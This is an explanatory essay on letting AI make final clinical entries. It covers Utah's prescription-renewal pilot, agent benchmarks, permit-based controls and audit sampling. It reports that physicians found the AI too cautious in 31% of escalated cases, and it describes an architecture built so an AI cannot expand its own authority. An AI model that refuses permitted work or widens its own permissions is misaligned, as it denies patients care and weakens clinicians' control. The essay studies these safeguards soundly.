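At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither physician would find appropriate. In phase 2, those 22 would reach a pharmacy before a physician saw them. Physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the clinical cases it escalated. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning it this way would help some patients, but the first five months' results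 would no longer describe the system in use.

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the state had begun an independent evaluation. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

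Doctronic's initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. The pilot's status under federal rules is also unresolved. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the FDA.

### What a dispensing record leaves out

The AI has a record of which drugs a patient has received, but it may lack the information needed to judge whether they are still safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a full chart may contain but a Surescripts record doesn't, including kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The office concedes that this information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

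The office nevertheless recommended encouraging access to the patient's chart rather than requiring it. It argued that emergency physicians and telehealth services often prescribe without a full chart, and that pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. Running out of medicine also harms patients, and the office cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

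The comparison with existing practice is fair, but it doesn't show that the missing information is unimportant. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list evidently needed more work after the launch. The same memo proposes a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and kidney checks for three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and Utah has since removed it.

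### What agents can do in test records

Newer agents attempt much broader work than a renewal. MIRA, a clinical AI agent described in *Nature* in 2026, reached 87.8% diagnostic accuracy on 311 cases in a simulated comparison with physicians, or about 38 wrong diagnoses. An agent that diagnoses correctly can still order the wrong dose, which this figure doesn't measure.

*PhysicianBench* tests the orders as well. Its 100 tasks come from real questions that primary care physicians sent to specialists at Stanford. For each task, an agent must find the relevant data, reason about them, create orders and write a note, which takes an average of 27 calls to the record system. Scripts check whether the right orders exist in the test record, and a language model grades parts of the reasoning and writing.

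In May 2026 the best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single try and 28% on all three tries. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures are not the current limit. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 46% chance of success on every try at every task, it would have completed only about 10% of the tasks on all three tries. The higher figure of 28% suggests that it could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, which is a reason to grant permission task by task.

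Each test runs on a separate server that holds one patient's record, and only the agent changes that record. In a live EHR, a colleague may enter the same order a minute earlier, or a new blood result may arrive while the agent is working. The test also has no pharmacist to query a strange dose, no nurse to give it and no patient to react to it. A high score would therefore justify a supervised hospital trial, but the hospital would still have to find out how the agent's orders interact with everyone else's work.

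### The argument for letting AI do more

Restricting an AI system to an advisory role is one way to limit it. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes another, which is to divide each action among separate components. For a potassium order, the AI would propose the dose, and a component with fixed rules would decide whether the hospital's policy allows it. Another component would issue a permit for that exact order, and a checker in front of the EHR would verify the permit before the order took effect. The AI never holds the key used to issue permits, so it can't expand its own authority, however capable it becomes.

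This works much like a commit check, except that a policy authorises each action instead of a physician. Routine work can proceed without waiting for a signature, and the arrangement is far safer than giving the AI the hospital's credentials and telling it to be careful. Like a commit check, it ensures that every action has a verified authorisation if nothing bypasses the checker, but the policy behind that authorisation may still be wrong.

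Goujon presents a conceptual model and reports no measured results. The model's figures, such as fixing faults in under a minute, are design targets. The model requires every autonomous action to be reversible, which is reasonable for a price change, one of the book's examples, but would exclude many medical orders.

Separating the components doesn't tell a hospital when to extend the AI's authority. The American Medical Association's principle that AI should earn its authority through evidence points to an answer, but how much evidence is enough depends on how rare and how serious the errors are. If reviewers find no serious errors in $n$ independent cases, the true error rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as about

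$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For Utah's 250 prescriptions per drug group, that limit is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Utah's first phase can therefore expose common faults but could easily miss a rare and fatal drug interaction.

### The argument for keeping a person's approval

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the reply from the state's licensing division and AI policy office (DOPL and OAIP, 2026). The state kept the pilot running but later set up a joint working group with the board.

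The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects on clinical grounds to AI approving prescription renewals without a physician's review at the time. It argues that a renewal can depend on symptoms, test results, other illnesses and the patient's goals, and that a request for more tablets may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A physician may also notice something the rules leave out, such as a patient who sounds confused.

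This argument is strongest when the physician knows the patient or takes time over the request, and weaker when a covering physician is clearing a queue of renewals for patients they don't know. Human approval also takes time, and the review time per error caught rises steeply as drafts improve and reviewers become less attentive. For a low-risk renewal, physicians may do more good by using that time elsewhere.

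A hospital doesn't have to let software do a task just because evidence shows that it can, and Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional. If a physician already sees the patient every morning and can sign a potassium order in seconds, automatic ordering would save little and add a new way to fail. A patient in a remote county who can't get an appointment before their tablets run out has much more to gain from automatic renewal. The AMA's principle sets a minimum standard for delegation, and the hospital still has to show that delegating is worthwhile.

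### Undoing an entry after others have acted

How much a correction can still undo depends on what others have done by the time it arrives.

| Wrong entry | What happens next | What a correction can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falsely low potassium result | A physician orders potassium, perhaps within minutes | Stop doses not yet given | Doses already swallowed |
| "No referral needed" after an eye screening | Usually nothing for a year | Bring the patient back | Sight lost in the meantime |
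| "Normal" on an X-ray that shows a tumour | The patient goes home | Bring the patient back | The tumour's growth |
| A renewal of a drug that has become unsafe | The patient collects the tablets and takes one a day | Stop the remaining tablets | Harm from the tablets already taken |

By this test, none of the four entries is fully reversible. They differ in how quickly harm builds up and how likely someone is to notice it. A wrong referral to an eye specialist is fairly safe because the next step is an expert examination. No such check follows a wrong all-clear, so letting software enter all-clears requires stronger evidence beforehand and more auditing afterwards.

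The amount of medication an entry authorizes also matters. If a physician discovers on day 10 that a 90-day renewal was a mistake, the patient can stop taking the drug and return the remaining 80 tablets, but a single large dose of potassium can't be stopped partway. Limiting a renewal to 30 days reduces the harm further if nobody notices the mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed this limit for the first renewal of certain blood thinners, followed by a physician visit at about day 90.

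Refusing to write an entry can also be unsafe. Some drugs on Utah's list, such as the beta blocker propranolol, can be dangerous to stop suddenly. An AI system that declines to renew one of them has to get the patient to a physician before the tablets run out.

### Conditions for delegating an entry

Success in these cases depends on much the same conditions. The task must be narrow enough to test, and someone must be able to tell afterwards whether the entry was right. Harm from a wrong entry should build up slowly enough for people to intervene. The software must send uncertain entries to a person, and people must audit a sample of the rest. The organisation must be able to withdraw the software's permission quickly.

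Agreement with physicians is a weak measure of correctness, because the software and the physician may both lack the same kidney test result. For prescription renewals, following patients and counting hospital admissions, abnormal blood results and missed doses would be better. Those outcomes take longer to collect, which is a reason to keep human review longer.

A sampled audit finds patterns better than single mistakes. If reviewers check a random 10% of entries, the chance that they examine at least one of $k$ entries with the same fault is

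$$1 - 0.9^k$$

If reviewers check a random 10% of entries, they have a 10% chance of seeing a single faulty entry and about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of 22. They also have to recognise the fault, and by then 22 patients may have received the wrong drug. Checking 10% of entries may be enough for acne cream, but it is far too little for blood thinners.

Utah's newest pilots have the clearest rules for granting and withdrawing an AI's permission to make the final entry. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla Health's AI may write first-time prescriptions for topical acne medicines. Two physicians initially review every prescription. To advance, the AI must reach 95% agreement and pass on every case that needs a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company to report a severe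 adverse event within 24 hours, and the pilot then returns to full physician review.

Returning to full physician review works as a safeguard only if enough physicians are available. If a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and each takes two minutes to review, physicians would need about 333 hours a month to review them all. A company that has cut its reviewing staff would have to stop the service or rush the reviews.

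A hospital could meet these conditions for some potassium orders:

| Condition | A possible rule for potassium by mouth |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Adults with a level between 3.0 and 3.4, a recent normal kidney test and no drug that raises potassium |
| Measurable correctness | A repeat blood test after the dose |
| Limited harm | One small dose per order, with no further dose until the repeat result arrives |
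| Route to a human | A physician decides if data are missing or conflicting, or if a nurse or the patient asks |
| Sampled audit | A pharmacist reviews a random sample, including patients the AI declined to treat |
| Withdrawal | One switch turns all new AI orders back into drafts |

Staff still use the draft-and-sign process every day for cases outside this scope, such as the patient at 2.9, so they will be familiar with it if the hospital has to turn off automatic ordering.
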